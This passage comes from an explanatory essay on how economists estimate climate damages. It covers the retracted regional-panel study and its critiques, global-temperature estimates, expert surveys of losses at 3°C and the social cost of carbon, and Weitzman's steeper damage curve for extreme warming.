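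Central banks soon used these estimates. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group that now includes 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios for assessing climate risks to banks and the wider economy. In November 2024, it adopted a damage function based on the paper (NGFS, 2024). Its estimates of the world GDP loss in 2050 rose from 2–5%, depending on the scenario, to 7–15%. Most of the increase came from the assumption that the effects of a climate shock persist. NGFS had deliberately used adverse assumptions in earlier scenarios because it thought its old damage function probably underestimated losses, but it switched to median assumptions with the new function. In effect, it gave up a safety margin because it trusted the new paper more than its predecessor, although it warned users that the uncertainty was wide.

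*Too Big to Fail*, a critical newsletter article by Pielke, lists other official bodies that used the study: the US Congressional Budget Office, the OECD, the World Bank and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility.

In August 2025 Nature published two critiques. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang (a co-author of the 2015 study) repeated the analysis, removing one country at a time from the data. According to the Daily Herald, removing any country except Uzbekistan made only a slight difference. The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports that without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% for 2050 and from 62% to 23% for 2100.

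The Uzbek data wrongly showed GDP falling by nearly 90% in 2000 and some regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank data, cited in Fergana's *Nature* article on the critique, put the country's annual growth over 40 years between −0.2% and 7.7%. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the problem to the figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted into local currency at market exchange rates instead of purchasing-power rates. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the data contained a false jump between 1999 and 2000.

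One small country could have so much influence among 1,600 regions because ordinary regression minimises the sum of squared errors. An observation 90 points from the fitted value adds 900 times as much to that sum as one 3 points away. The model also related growth to up to ten years of earlier weather, so it could use a decade of Uzbek temperatures and rainfall to fit a collapse that never happened.

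The critics pointed out that the result without Uzbekistan was close to earlier estimates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 2015 study's figure of 23% by 2100 also came from a panel regression that had its own weaknesses.

#### How many independent regions?

The second critique concerned the margin of error. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, accepted that the regional data set had about ten times as many observations as a national one, but argued that it contained far less than ten times as much information. If every region of a country had identical data, dividing the country into regions would add no information.

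Schötz checked the residuals for correlation. Residuals for regions in the same country had an average correlation of 0.65, while residuals for different years in the same region were almost uncorrelated. Kotz and his co-authors had allowed for correlation over time but not between regions.

Under a standard formula, the average of n observations with pairwise correlation ρ is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent observations. The data set has about 20 regions per country, so with ρ at 0.65, their average is as precise as one from about 1.5 independent regions (20 / 13.35). The correlation reduces precision less in a regression where the regions have different weather, but neighbouring regions often share hot years.

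Schötz recalculated the uncertainty using clusters, groups of observations that may be correlated with each other. When the clusters allowed for correlation within countries, annual mean temperature, the paper's most important predictor, no longer had a significant effect at any lag. The first year in which high and low emissions gave distinguishable losses moved from 2049 to beyond 2100. Tests for choosing between models tended to favour dropping most or all of the climate variables, which explained little of the variation in growth. The model explained 29.1% of it with all the climate variables and ten lags of each, and 25.5% without them. These data are compatible with a wide range of losses, including zero, but they don't show that the damage is zero.

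#### The revision and what came after it

The authors broadly accepted both criticisms and posted a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data and removed growth rates that spanned a change of data source. They added a quadratic trend to control for changes in growth unrelated to climate. They also allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) and its later questions and answers give these results:

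| Estimate for mid-century | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Median income loss | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Likely range | 11% to 29% | 6% to 31% |
| Yearly damage | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Damage relative to the cost of a 2°C limit | 6 times | 5 times |

PIK emphasised that the central estimate had hardly moved, and that removing Uzbekistan now left the result within the main range. Hsiang, illuminem reports, objected to changing an experiment's set-up to get the answer one wants. Adding a trend had a legitimate purpose, because it makes the model less sensitive to odd data. But growth regressions are sensitive to trends, and the authors chose this one after seeing the critique. The agreement between 18.8% and 17.4% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the data and the trend changed together, and correcting the data alone could have moved the estimate much further.

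The 500 km limit is also still disputed. In a statement to the news site Retraction Watch, PIK (2025) said the authors chose it because correlations decay with distance, and also showed results for 1,000 km and for clustering by country. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still left out many strong correlations, because regions in the same economy are correlated however far apart they are.

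His figures support this. Regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart had a correlation of 0.66, practically the same as for closer ones. For regions that far apart in different countries, it was about zero. Average correlation can therefore fall with distance because most distant pairs are in different countries, even though distant regions of China or the United States remain strongly correlated. A 500 km limit treats those regions as independent.

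On 3 December 2025 the authors retracted the paper, after Nature judged the changes too substantial for a correction. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) said the authors would submit a new version for peer review. No republished version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take it into account when applying the scenarios. It promised an updated method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and said a new independent scientific committee would advise on them. NGFS's list of publications included no new long-term scenarios as of late October 2026, so the current ones relied for at least most of a year on a paper that its authors had retracted.

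The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, defended the field in *Climate economics isn't broken*. It reported that its own estimates, from data without the Uzbek error, agreed with the paper's in sign and order of magnitude. It also described an argument by Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking group, that adding up so many lagged effects probably exaggerated the damage. The independent data rule out Uzbekistan as the only source of a large loss, but they don't help much with persistence or correlated errors if EDHEC's study handles these the same way as the paper.

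### Using global temperature instead

Dividing countries into smaller regions cannot recover anything that the panel method removes by design. Step 2 subtracts whatever happens to all countries in the same year, so if a globally hot year harms every economy at once, that harm is subtracted along with the effects of world recessions.

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) base their estimate on these common effects. They argue that storms, droughts and extreme rain depend more on ocean temperatures and moisture across the globe than on the average temperature of the country where they occur. The January 2026 version of the paper uses two data sets, one covering 173 countries from 1960 to 2019 and another covering 43 countries from 1860 to 2019.

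Global temperature and GDP have both risen over time, so a simple correlation between them would mean little. Bilal and Känzig instead tracked world GDP for ten years after temperature shocks. These are departures from the long-run temperature trend, caused by events such as El Niño or volcanic eruptions. In the 1960–2019 data, the loss peaked six years after the shock, when a shock scaled to 1°C had reduced GDP per person by 14% (95% confidence interval 6% to 22%). In the longer data set, the peak loss was 18%.

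These are responses to temporary warming, since the temperature soon settles about half a degree above normal after a 1°C shock. To estimate the effect of permanent warming, they divided the accumulated loss of GDP by the accumulated extra warmth. This gave a loss of 22% per degree of permanent warming in the shorter data set and 34% in the longer one. When they applied a similar method to each country's own temperature, they found a loss of only about 3%, in line with earlier studies.

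They then used the result to estimate a damage function in a growth model. With 3°C of warming by 2100, 2°C above the 2024 level, world GDP per person would be 53% lower than without the additional warming (95% interval 29% to 77%). The social cost of carbon exceeds $1,200 a tonne, compared with $149 when they used local temperatures. These estimates assume level effects, so the large loss does not come from compounding growth effects.

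In November 2024, Bilal and Känzig reported a loss of 12% of output per degree of warming and a social cost of carbon of $1,367. By 2026, when the Quarterly Journal of Economics published the paper, the estimated loss had risen to over 20% per degree, but the social cost of carbon was slightly lower. Much of the apparent increase in the loss probably comes from reporting the effect of a permanent degree of warming instead of a temporary one.

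There are good reasons to take the argument about common effects seriously, but relying on global temperature leaves few observations. The planet has only one average temperature each year, so the years from 1960 to 2019 provide just 60, however many countries the data cover. The method also can no longer remove other worldwide events by subtracting each year's average. Bilal and Känzig instead controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates. They report similar results when they leave out El Niño and volcanic eruptions.

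Curtin and Burgess disagree about how robust the results are. Curtin reports that the results from the shorter data set, which Bilal and Känzig used to calibrate their damage function, are sensitive to the treatment of El Niño and to long-run controls. The longer data set gives more stable results but leaves out many of the countries most vulnerable to climate change. They also question the assumption that a tenth of a degree of warming from El Niño has the same effect as a tenth of a degree from greenhouse gases. El Niño shifts rainfall and storms in its own pattern, so some of its economic harm may have little to do with global temperature.

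When the first version came out, the Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* dismissed its social cost of carbon, then $1,056, as far outside the range of earlier estimates. That justifies closer scrutiny but isn't evidence of an error, especially as most earlier estimates left out common effects. Owen and Schneider (2026) make a more useful criticism in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*. They think the global approach may well detect losses that spread through trade and supply chains, but object that it combines very different countries and industries into one number without showing where or how the losses occur. They also report that the estimate is already in Howard and Sterner's updated meta-analysis and could influence the next NGFS scenarios.

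The 2026 version implies that world GDP per person would be more than 20% higher today if the planet had not warmed between 1960 and 2019. Bilal and Känzig explain that nobody noticed because the loss built up in small steps, hidden by ordinary economic fluctuations. This is possible, but it also means that people cannot easily confirm or refute the estimate from their everyday experience of the economy.

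### What observed variation can settle

The evidence is strongest for the immediate effects of local heat. Hot years reduce output in poor countries and on farms, and economists can estimate those losses without knowing much about the world in 2100. The panel method is clearly better for this than lists of prices and quantities. Economists can also use it to detect a damage function that is badly wrong near present temperatures, such as one that implies a hot year does no harm in places where harvests regularly fail.

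One reasonable argument for extending the results further is that the countries in the data already span a wide range of temperatures. A temperate country that warmed by 3°C would still be cooler than many countries are now, so for most of the world the 2015 curve by Burke and his co-authors does not extrapolate beyond observed temperatures. But the curve assumes that a warmer France would respond to heat as today's hotter countries do. Curtin notes that El Salvador, a tropical service economy, and Iraq, a desert oil state, have the same average temperature but different relationships between temperature and GDP. The argument also fails for the hottest countries, since no country today has the climate they would have after another 3°C of warming. It fails, too, for everything that depends on the planet as a whole, including sea level and the price of food after several major harvests fail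 together.

A more precise estimate would not remove these problems, because a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if the equation is right. The equation assumes that small, temporary changes in temperature have the same effects per degree as large, lasting ones. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that their conversion to permanent warming depends on this assumption, as the earlier estimates do. Pindyck concluded for similar reasons that such studies cannot be used to calibrate an IAM.

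Even if the equation were right, the effect would have to be estimated very precisely. Bilal and Känzig's local estimate, a 1% loss from a 1°C shock, was not significant at the 5% level, so its standard error must have been more than about half a point. Suppose a much better study reduced the standard error to a tenth of a point per degree, and the effect was on growth. At 3°C, an error of that size would be 0.3 points of growth a year. After 80 years it would change the estimated level of output by about 21%, nearly seven times the total loss that DICE-2023 assumes at 3°C.

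The damage may still be large. Curtin and Burgess say that their criticism does not dismiss the harm from carbon emissions or the case for reducing them. Hsiang (2025), in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change*, reviews evidence on output, health, conflict, food, disasters and migration, and argues that together it points to substantial and unequal losses. Agreement across such different outcomes is good evidence that unmitigated warming would be harmful, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage loss of GDP at 3°C.

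## Surveys of experts on climate damages

When economists cannot estimate the loss at 3°C of warming from price lists and weather records, they can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numbers or probabilities. The answers can cover harms that nobody has measured, if the respondents think of them. Surveys since 1994 have mostly produced larger loss estimates than the damage functions in use at the time. But the estimates depend heavily on how the analyst combines the answers, and nobody can yet check them against the actual loss.

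### Nordhaus's 19 experts

*Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) reports in-depth interviews with 19 specialists, ten of them economists. Nordhaus asked for a best guess, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile for the loss of world output in each of three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (Howard and Sylvan, 2016) reports that the best guesses for 3°C had a mean of 3.6% and a median of 1.9%.

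Eighteen of the experts completed this part, and *Climate Change Policy: Quantifying Uncertainties for Damages and Optimal Carbon Taxes* (Tim Roughgarden and Stephen Schneider, 1999) lists each expert's answers. The best guesses for 3°C of warming ranged from zero to 21%. Two guesses, 21% and 16.3%, account for more than half of the mean, and the other 16 average 1.7%. The mean lies between 3% and 5%, but no expert gave an answer in that range.

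Natural scientists expected a mean loss of 13.0%, environmental economists 6.6%, and the remaining respondents, mostly mainstream economists, 1.5%. However, the only answers in the table that can produce the natural scientists' averages come from two people, who expected losses of 21% and 5%. There is probably a gap between disciplines, since a much larger survey later found one in the same direction, but two people are too few to show how big it is.

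Nordhaus used a trimmed mean of the survey answers, leaving out the three highest and three lowest, to test how sensitive DICE was to its damage function. At 3°C the trimmed mean is about 1.8%, half the ordinary mean. Trimming is a standard protection against outliers, but Roughgarden and Schneider pointed out that here it removed every natural scientist's answer.

It is also unclear what the experts thought they were estimating. Howard and Sylvan describe the question as covering only market losses, whereas Roughgarden and Schneider say it implicitly included non-market losses. Since people who reused the data disagree about this, the original respondents may have too.

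Because Nordhaus asked about two temperatures, Roughgarden and Schneider could estimate the shape of the damage curve instead of assuming it. They fitted the form aTᵇ to the mean losses of 3.6% at 3°C and 10.4% at 6°C:

b = log(10.4 / 3.6) / log 2 ≈ 1.53

The experts' estimates imply that doubling the warming multiplies the loss by about 2.9, compared with four under DICE's quadratic damage function. The exponent on warming was 1.87 for the mainstream group and 1.01, or almost linear, for environmental economists.

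Roughgarden and Schneider also used the experts' low and high estimates of damage. In 27 of 36 cases, the high estimate was further from the best guess than the low one. They pooled the experts' distributions, drew 1,000 damage functions from them and ran DICE with each. In the original model, the optimal carbon tax for 1995 was about $5 per ton of carbon. Across the new runs, the median was $23, the mean was $40, and one run in twenty gave more than $190. Only about a third of the difference between $5 and $40 came from the experts' higher average damage. The rest arose because draws with very high damage raise the optimal tax much more than draws with low damage reduce it.

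### How one answer became a damage function

Howard and Sylvan, who work at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, put Nordhaus's 3°C question to a much larger group in 2015. (Howard is also the co-author of the meta-analysis with Sterner.) They looked for everyone who had published on climate change in a leading economics or environmental economics journal since 1994. They invited 1,103 people and got 365 replies, but only 234 of those answered the question about damage. It asked for the most likely effect on world output of 3°C of warming by 2090, after adaptation and including non-market harm. The mean answer was a loss of 10.2% and the median was 5.5%. (Their later report gives 9.2% and 5% for the same survey.)

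To turn an answer into a damage function, they used it as the anchor point for DICE's quadratic:

ψ₂ = loss / 9

For the mean answer, the coefficient is 0.102 / 9 = 0.0113. Howard and Sylvan put this coefficient into the DICE-2013R model and changed nothing else. The social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from $23 to $113 a tonne.

The table repeats the calculation for other answers. Howard and Sylvan do not report a social cost of carbon for the median, so the figure here is interpolated between their results for losses of 3.6% and 7.1%.

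| Answer used | Loss at 3°C | ψ₂ | Implied loss at 6°C | SCC for 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's survey, mean | 3.6% | 0.0040 | 14.4% | $35 |
| 2015 survey, median | 5.5% | 0.0061 | 22.0% | about $56 |
| 2015 survey, mean for authors in economics journals | 7.1% | 0.0079 | 28.4% | $74 |
| 2015 survey, mean for all | 10.2% | 0.0113 | 40.8% | $113 |
| 2015 survey, mean for authors in environmental journals | 11.5% | 0.0128 | 46.0% | $132 |

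Nobody in the 2015 survey gave an estimate for 6°C, so the losses in that column come entirely from the quadratic form.

Howard and Sylvan tried other forms too. Their respondents had also said when they thought climate change would start to harm the world economy on balance, and the typical answer corresponded to about 1°C of warming. A curve that passes through zero at both 0°C and 1°C, and through 10.2% at 3°C, has the equation

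loss = 1.70 × (T² − T) per cent

This curve shows a small gain below 1°C, then losses that rise more steeply and reach 51% at 6°C. It raised the social cost of carbon to $144. Applying an older DICE formula, which stops losses from exceeding 100% of output, to the simple quadratic lowered the social cost of carbon to $96. The same survey answer therefore gave values from $96 to $144, depending on the shape of the curve.

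Howard and Sylvan had more trouble with catastrophes. Their respondents gave a mean probability of 22%, and a median of 10%, that 3°C of warming by 2090 would permanently reduce world income by at least a quarter. Nordhaus's experts had given a mean of 4.8% and a median of 0.5% for the same event, and their answers were the basis for the catastrophe entry that dominated the DICE damage total of 2000. When Howard and Sylvan fitted one plausible distribution to the new answers, the social cost of carbon rose from $113 to $197. With distributions that allowed more extreme losses, DICE became unreliable and sometimes could not be solved without extra constraints.

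### The 2021 survey

*Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change* (Howard and Sylvan, 2021) describes a later survey of 2,169 invited economists, this time including authors in development economics journals. The 738 who took part expected damage of about 5% of world GDP a year by 2075 if the warming trend continued. *74% of economists favor drastic action on climate* (Hiar, 2021) identifies this as the median estimate for 3°C of warming by 2075. It is very close to the 2015 median, which is some evidence that the typical answer is stable.

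Respondents to this survey expected a loss of 6% if warming came faster, and somewhat lower losses, though still at least 4%, if it came more slowly or if the world was richer. DICE's damage function cannot represent the effect of either speed or wealth. About three-quarters of respondents also thought it likely that climate change would reduce growth rates. A single percentage loss does not show whether climate change slows growth or only lowers the level of output.

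### Why the mean and median give different models

In the 2015 survey the mean answer was nearly twice the median, so a modeller who chose the mean would get about twice the damage at every temperature. For example, suppose five experts expect losses of 2%, 4%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The median is 5% and the mean is 10.2%, close to the real survey. If the most pessimistic expert changes 30% to 60%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 16.2%.

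The real answers were skewed in the same way. A tenth of respondents expected a loss of 20% or more, and the largest estimate was 60%. Another tenth expected a loss of 1% or less, and one person expected a gain of 29%. Dropping the most extreme answers reduced the mean to 8.7% and the median to 5%, so those answers explain only a small part of the gap between them.

A policymaker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the expected loss is the average over the possibilities. The social cost of carbon is roughly proportional to the coefficient, so its expected value depends on the high answers too. The median is safer if the high answers come from people who misread the question or wanted to make a point. I do not think the survey can show which to use, since a sincere answer of 40% looks the same as a careless one.

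Howard and Sylvan asked each expert for a median, not an expected loss. If most experts see more room for bad surprises than good ones, as the experts in Nordhaus's survey did, then their expected losses are higher than the medians they gave, and even the mean of the answers would understate the loss the group expects.

### Pindyck's survey and the average social cost of carbon

Howard and Sylvan wanted to keep IAMs and give them better parameters. Pindyck thinks we can learn very little from the models and wanted to replace them with expert opinion. *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018) describes a survey he carried out in 2016 and published in a journal in 2019.

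Pindyck searched for climate publications from the previous ten years, kept the most-cited tenth in each of five research areas, and emailed 6,833 of the researchers who wrote them. About 1,000 replied, but many left questions blank or gave answers that made no sense. About 9% of those contacted gave usable replies, and 534 replies remained after he removed outliers.

Pindyck asked experts for the probability that, without new climate policies, climate change would reduce world GDP in 2066 by at least 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. He also asked for the most likely loss in 2066 and 2150, the expected growth of emissions, the emissions growth rate that would make a 20% loss very unlikely, and a discount rate. He did not ask about the damage at any particular temperature, so someone who expects severe warming with mild effects can give the same answers as someone who expects mild warming with severe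 effects. The survey therefore cannot be used to calibrate a damage function, though Pindyck does not need one.

The usual social cost of carbon is the harm from one extra tonne, which no expert could estimate without a model. Pindyck instead calculates an average over a very large cut in emissions:

average SCC = B₀ / ΔE

Here B₀ is the present value of the output saved by removing the extreme outcomes, and ΔE is the total cut in emissions needed to remove them. He defines an extreme outcome as a loss of 20% of GDP or more.

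#### A worked example

Pindyck illustrates the method with an imaginary expert who holds these beliefs about the loss of GDP in 50 years:

| Loss of GDP | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 10% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up gives an expected loss of 5.1%.
2. Without the 20% and 50% outcomes, and with the other probabilities scaled up to total 100%, the expected loss is 2.3%. Removing the extremes therefore saves about 2.8% of GDP in year 50.
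3. Pindyck assumes that losses grow gradually towards a maximum, in proportion to 1 − e^(−0.01t). They reach 39% of the maximum by year 50, so the saving eventually rises to about 7.1% of GDP.
4. GDP grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%, so all future GDP is worth 50 years of today's GDP. Because the saving starts at zero and builds up slowly, it is worth only 7.1% of 16.7 years of GDP, or about 1.18 years. With world GDP at $75 trillion, that is $89 trillion.
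5. To avoid the extremes, emissions have to fall by 2% a year instead of rising by 2%. Discounted at 4%, the rising path is worth 50 years of current emissions and the falling path 16.7 years. The difference is about 33 years of emissions, or 1.1 trillion tonnes.
6. Dividing $89 trillion by 1.1 trillion tonnes gives an average SCC of $81 a tonne.

Pindyck discounts tonnes because he assumes that the real cost of avoiding a tonne stays constant, which makes a cut in the distant future cheaper in present-value terms. A higher discount rate therefore shrinks both the benefits and the discounted tonnes. Raising the rate from 2.5% to 6% reduces the benefits by a factor of about 27, but the average SCC only falls from $121 to $65.

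The two extreme outcomes have a combined probability of 9% but account for nearly 60% of the expected loss. In another version of the example, Pindyck considers a steeper emissions cut that prevents all damage. The average SCC is then $124, or $55 if the expert thinks the extreme outcomes are impossible. This large effect is his main reason for asking about catastrophes, which the usual central estimates largely leave out.

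#### What the experts answered

The real respondents were more worried than the imaginary one. A distribution fitted to all their answers gives about a 26% chance that climate change will reduce GDP by a fifth or more within 50 years. Pindyck calculated the average SCC both by averaging the separate values he worked out for each respondent and by fitting a single distribution to each group's pooled answers. The ranges below come from fitting different types of distribution.

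| Group | Average of individual values | From pooled answers |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | $291 | $209 to $295 |
| Economists | $174 | $149 to $348 |
| Climate scientists | $316 | $200 to $270 |
| More confident respondents | not given | $108 to $138 |
| More confident, with more outliers removed | not given | $67 to $86 |

Every figure here is higher than the roughly $40 the US government was using at the time. Climate scientists' individual values are far above economists', much as in Nordhaus's survey. But the pooled answers overlap, and economists come out higher with one type of distribution, so the gap between disciplines depends partly on the statistical method.

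Confidence made more difference. Pindyck asked respondents to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and 230 of the 534 rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or higher. This group expected about the same most likely loss as everyone else but thought extreme losses less probable, which roughly halved the SCC. Pindyck leaves readers to choose between about $80, if they trust economists and confident respondents more, and closer to $200, if they count everyone equally. I would be wary of the lower figure, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Howard and Sylvan cite research showing that people who rate themselves as highly informed do not necessarily give better answers.

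### Asking the people who publish the estimates

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, surveyed a narrower group, researchers who had published estimates of the social cost of carbon. They collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and contacted the studies' 176 authors in May 2022. They received 68 replies, 48 of them complete.

Each author estimated the average SCC in the published literature, then gave their own best estimate with everything considered. The literature estimates averaged $60 a tonne, and the best estimates averaged $142. Respondents attributed the largest single part of the difference, $16, to the damage function. They attributed another $13 to the assumption that people can easily replace lost nature with more goods, and $8 to lasting effects on growth.

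These authors were judging a literature they had written themselves, so they are well informed about its weaknesses. Still, it is a little surprising that more than four-fifths think the published numbers are too low. One reason may be that researchers usually change one or two features of a standard model at a time, so each paper keeps most of the assumptions its authors would like to replace.

The survey also came close to testing the experts' knowledge of the literature, probably by accident. They guessed that the mean of the published estimates was $60, but Moore and colleagues had calculated it as $132. The error is partly excusable, because the median was only $39, a few very high estimates pull up the mean, and the official US figure at the time was around $50. Still, the experts were far off on a quantity they could in principle have looked up, and their "much higher" best estimate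 of $142 was close to the literature's true mean.

Moore and colleagues then reweighted the published estimates to match the experts' views on discount rates and on which features a good model should include. This gave a mean of $283, twice the experts' direct estimate. Experts who approve of each feature seem either not to add up the features' effects or not to believe the published models' estimates of those effects.

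### Who answers, and what they have read

Most of the people invited to these surveys gave no estimate of damage. In the 2015 survey, 869 of the 1,103 did not. If all 869 had answered 3%, the mean would have been 4.5% instead of 10.2%. There is no evidence that they would have, but the replies alone cannot rule it out. Pindyck worried that people with strong views were more likely to respond, and that some might have exaggerated to influence policy. His confidentiality rules stopped him from comparing those who replied with those who did not.

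He also describes a subtler bias. Someone estimating a true probability of 2% can be too low by at most two percentage points, but too high by as many as 98. Random mistakes about rare events therefore raise the average, even if everyone is honest. Other errors would lower it. For example, some respondents may have forgotten to include harm to health and ecosystems in their estimates of losses.

Wording can also influence answers. Pindyck told respondents in his survey's introduction that emissions growth might fall to about 2% a year under existing policies, and their average estimate of that growth rate was 2.3%. This was one of the few questions on which they largely agreed, possibly because they had just read a suggested answer.

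A larger sample does not fix these problems, and it does little to reduce errors that come from shared sources. Howard and Sylvan give a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 11.5% for their mean, but this measures only the uncertainty from sampling some economists rather than all of them. The respondents read the same journals and may repeat the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts had a correlation of just 0.2, then by the formula used earlier for regions of a country, 234 experts would carry about as much information as five independent ones.

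Expert surveys add to the circularity found in the meta-analyses. Nordhaus's interviews supplied one of the estimates in the Tol survey used to calibrate DICE-2013. Howard and Sylvan then recalibrated DICE using later questionnaires, answered by economists who had often read about the model.

### What the disagreement reveals

Pindyck regards the spread of answers as one of the most useful results. With the same 3% discount rate for everyone, individual SCC values still ranged from close to zero to about $1,800, and around a third were below $100. He argues that such wide disagreement casts doubt on any model that assumes the damage is well known. A modeller who chooses one coefficient in effect picks one of these experts and ignores the others.

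Experts' estimates of climate damages did not clearly converge over two decades of research. The standard deviation of the estimated loss at 3°C was 5.7 percentage points in Nordhaus's survey and 11.5 in the 2015 survey. However, the two surveys covered different groups of experts. The average estimated loss also rose, so the spread became somewhat smaller relative to the mean.

Respondents agreed much more about the direction of the effect than about its size. In 2015 about 90% thought climate change would be harming the world economy by 2050, and 2% thought it never would. These answers support a positive damage coefficient more strongly than they support any particular value.

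Some of the disagreement is about values, which more data would not resolve. Moore and colleagues found the most division over distributional weighting, which counts a dollar lost by a poor person as worse than a dollar lost by a rich one. About a fifth of respondents did not think it improved the estimates. Averaging the two groups' answers would represent neither view, so some researchers recommend presenting the estimates of groups with different outlooks separately, as Roughgarden and Schneider note. They derived a damage function for each discipline in Nordhaus's survey, but of these they ran only the natural scientists' in DICE. For most of their analysis they pooled all the experts because the groups were so small.

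### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Instead of counting everyone equally, an analyst could give more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk, developed the best-known method for doing this. It works roughly as follows:

1. The analyst prepares a set of test questions, called seed variables, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will know them soon, but the experts do not.
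2. For each question, every expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.
3. A calibration score measures how well the ranges did. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
4. An information score rewards narrow ranges, so that nobody can do well by answering "between zero and a trillion".
5. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight, and anyone whose calibration is too poor gets no weight at all. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the real question.

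Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. Expert A's ranges contain the truth nine times, with the true values spread evenly around A's medians. The standard calculation gives A a calibration score of about 0.68. Expert B is overconfident, and the truth falls outside B's ranges six times, three times above and three times below. B's score is about 0.002. Unless B's ranges were vastly more informative, A would get several hundred times as much weight as B, regardless of B's fame or publication record.

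In the 1990s, researchers used this method to study the consequences of nuclear accidents, including how a radioactive plume spreads through the air. They could test the experts on closely similar questions, using measurements from experiments with harmless tracer gases. No comparable experiment exists for climate damage. Howard and Sylvan considered test questions for their 2015 survey but left them out because good ones are so hard to find.

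An analyst could weight experts by how well they predict next year's wheat harvest or the cost of the coming hurricane season. But someone who predicts those well may know little about the effect of 3°C of warming on the world economy in 2090. Using these weights would mean extrapolating an expert's skill, much as modellers extrapolate the damage curve. At least some predictions about AI progress are tested within a year or two.

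In the 2021 survey, Howard and Sylvan asked for the change in world GDP in 2020 before the official figure was available. Respondents expected a fall of 3%, which was about right. But they answered in February 2021, after economic institutions had published estimates, so an accurate answer mainly showed that the respondent followed the news. Howard and Sylvan presented the question as context for the climate losses, and a single question is far too little to score anyone's accuracy. Howard and Sylvan also mention that the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended expert elicitation for other parts of these models but urged caution about using it for damages.

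Analysts can check whether a respondent's answers are consistent with each other. In the 2015 survey, some respondents gave a most likely loss of more than 25% but a low probability of losing that much. Howard and Sylvan found contradictions of this kind in about a quarter of the replies and removed them from part of their analysis. This check is worth doing, but it can't show whether an estimate is accurate, since a respondent could pass it with a loss of 1% or 40%.

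## What theory and model experiments show about extreme warming

Price lists, weather records and expert surveys mostly concern warming of about 3°C or less. For higher temperatures, economists can work out what different assumptions imply and swap damage functions in a model to see how the policy advice changes. The advice can depend heavily on losses at temperatures for which economists have no economic evidence.

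### Two curves that agree at 3°C

Martin Weitzman, whose 99% loss at 12°C appears in Howard and Sterner's data, wanted to know how far the DICE damage function might mislead people about extreme warming. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman, 2012), he took the 2008 version of the curve and added one term:

share of output left = 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

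The squared term is the 2008 DICE curve. Its 20.46 corresponds to a coefficient of 0.00239, which Weitzman took from Nordhaus's 2008 book and which is somewhat lower than the 0.0028388 that Bjordal and colleagues use. The new term has almost no effect at low temperatures. At 3°C, it is 3/6.081 raised to nearly the seventh power, which is less than 0.01. It overtakes the squared term a little above 3.6°C and dominates at higher temperatures, because doubling the warming multiplies it by 108.

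| Warming | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss on Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 2°C | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5°C | 8.7% | 24.6% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 12°C | 49.9% | 99.0% |

DICE-2023 gives the larger loss below about 3.2°C. The two curves differ by at most half a percentage point up to 3°C, too little to detect in data as noisy as national accounts, but by 37 points at 6°C.

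The two columns measure slightly different losses. Weitzman's are in "welfare-equivalent" consumption, meaning the fall in consumption that would be as bad for people as the warming. That includes harm to nature and health, which DICE covers only where estimates exist. But this difference is much too small to explain the gap at 6°C, because one large enough to do so would also separate the curves at 3°C.

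A different formula does not produce such a gap by itself either. Pindyck notes that Weitzman had earlier suggested another curve, in which the share of output left is exp(−βT²). If that curve is set to match DICE's loss of 3.12% at 3°C, it gives a loss of 11.9% at 6°C, close to the DICE figure. The 2012 curve is much steeper because Weitzman also chose the loss at 6°C.

### Where the 6°C and 12°C points came from

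Weitzman assumed a loss of 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C. He chose 6°C because it is about the most warming that people can picture, and because the IPCC and popular writers often use it as an upper bound. He also cited a 2009 survey in which 52 experts estimated the chances of triggering five tipping points, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest. Their answers implied that, on average, three of the five would be triggered at about 6°C.

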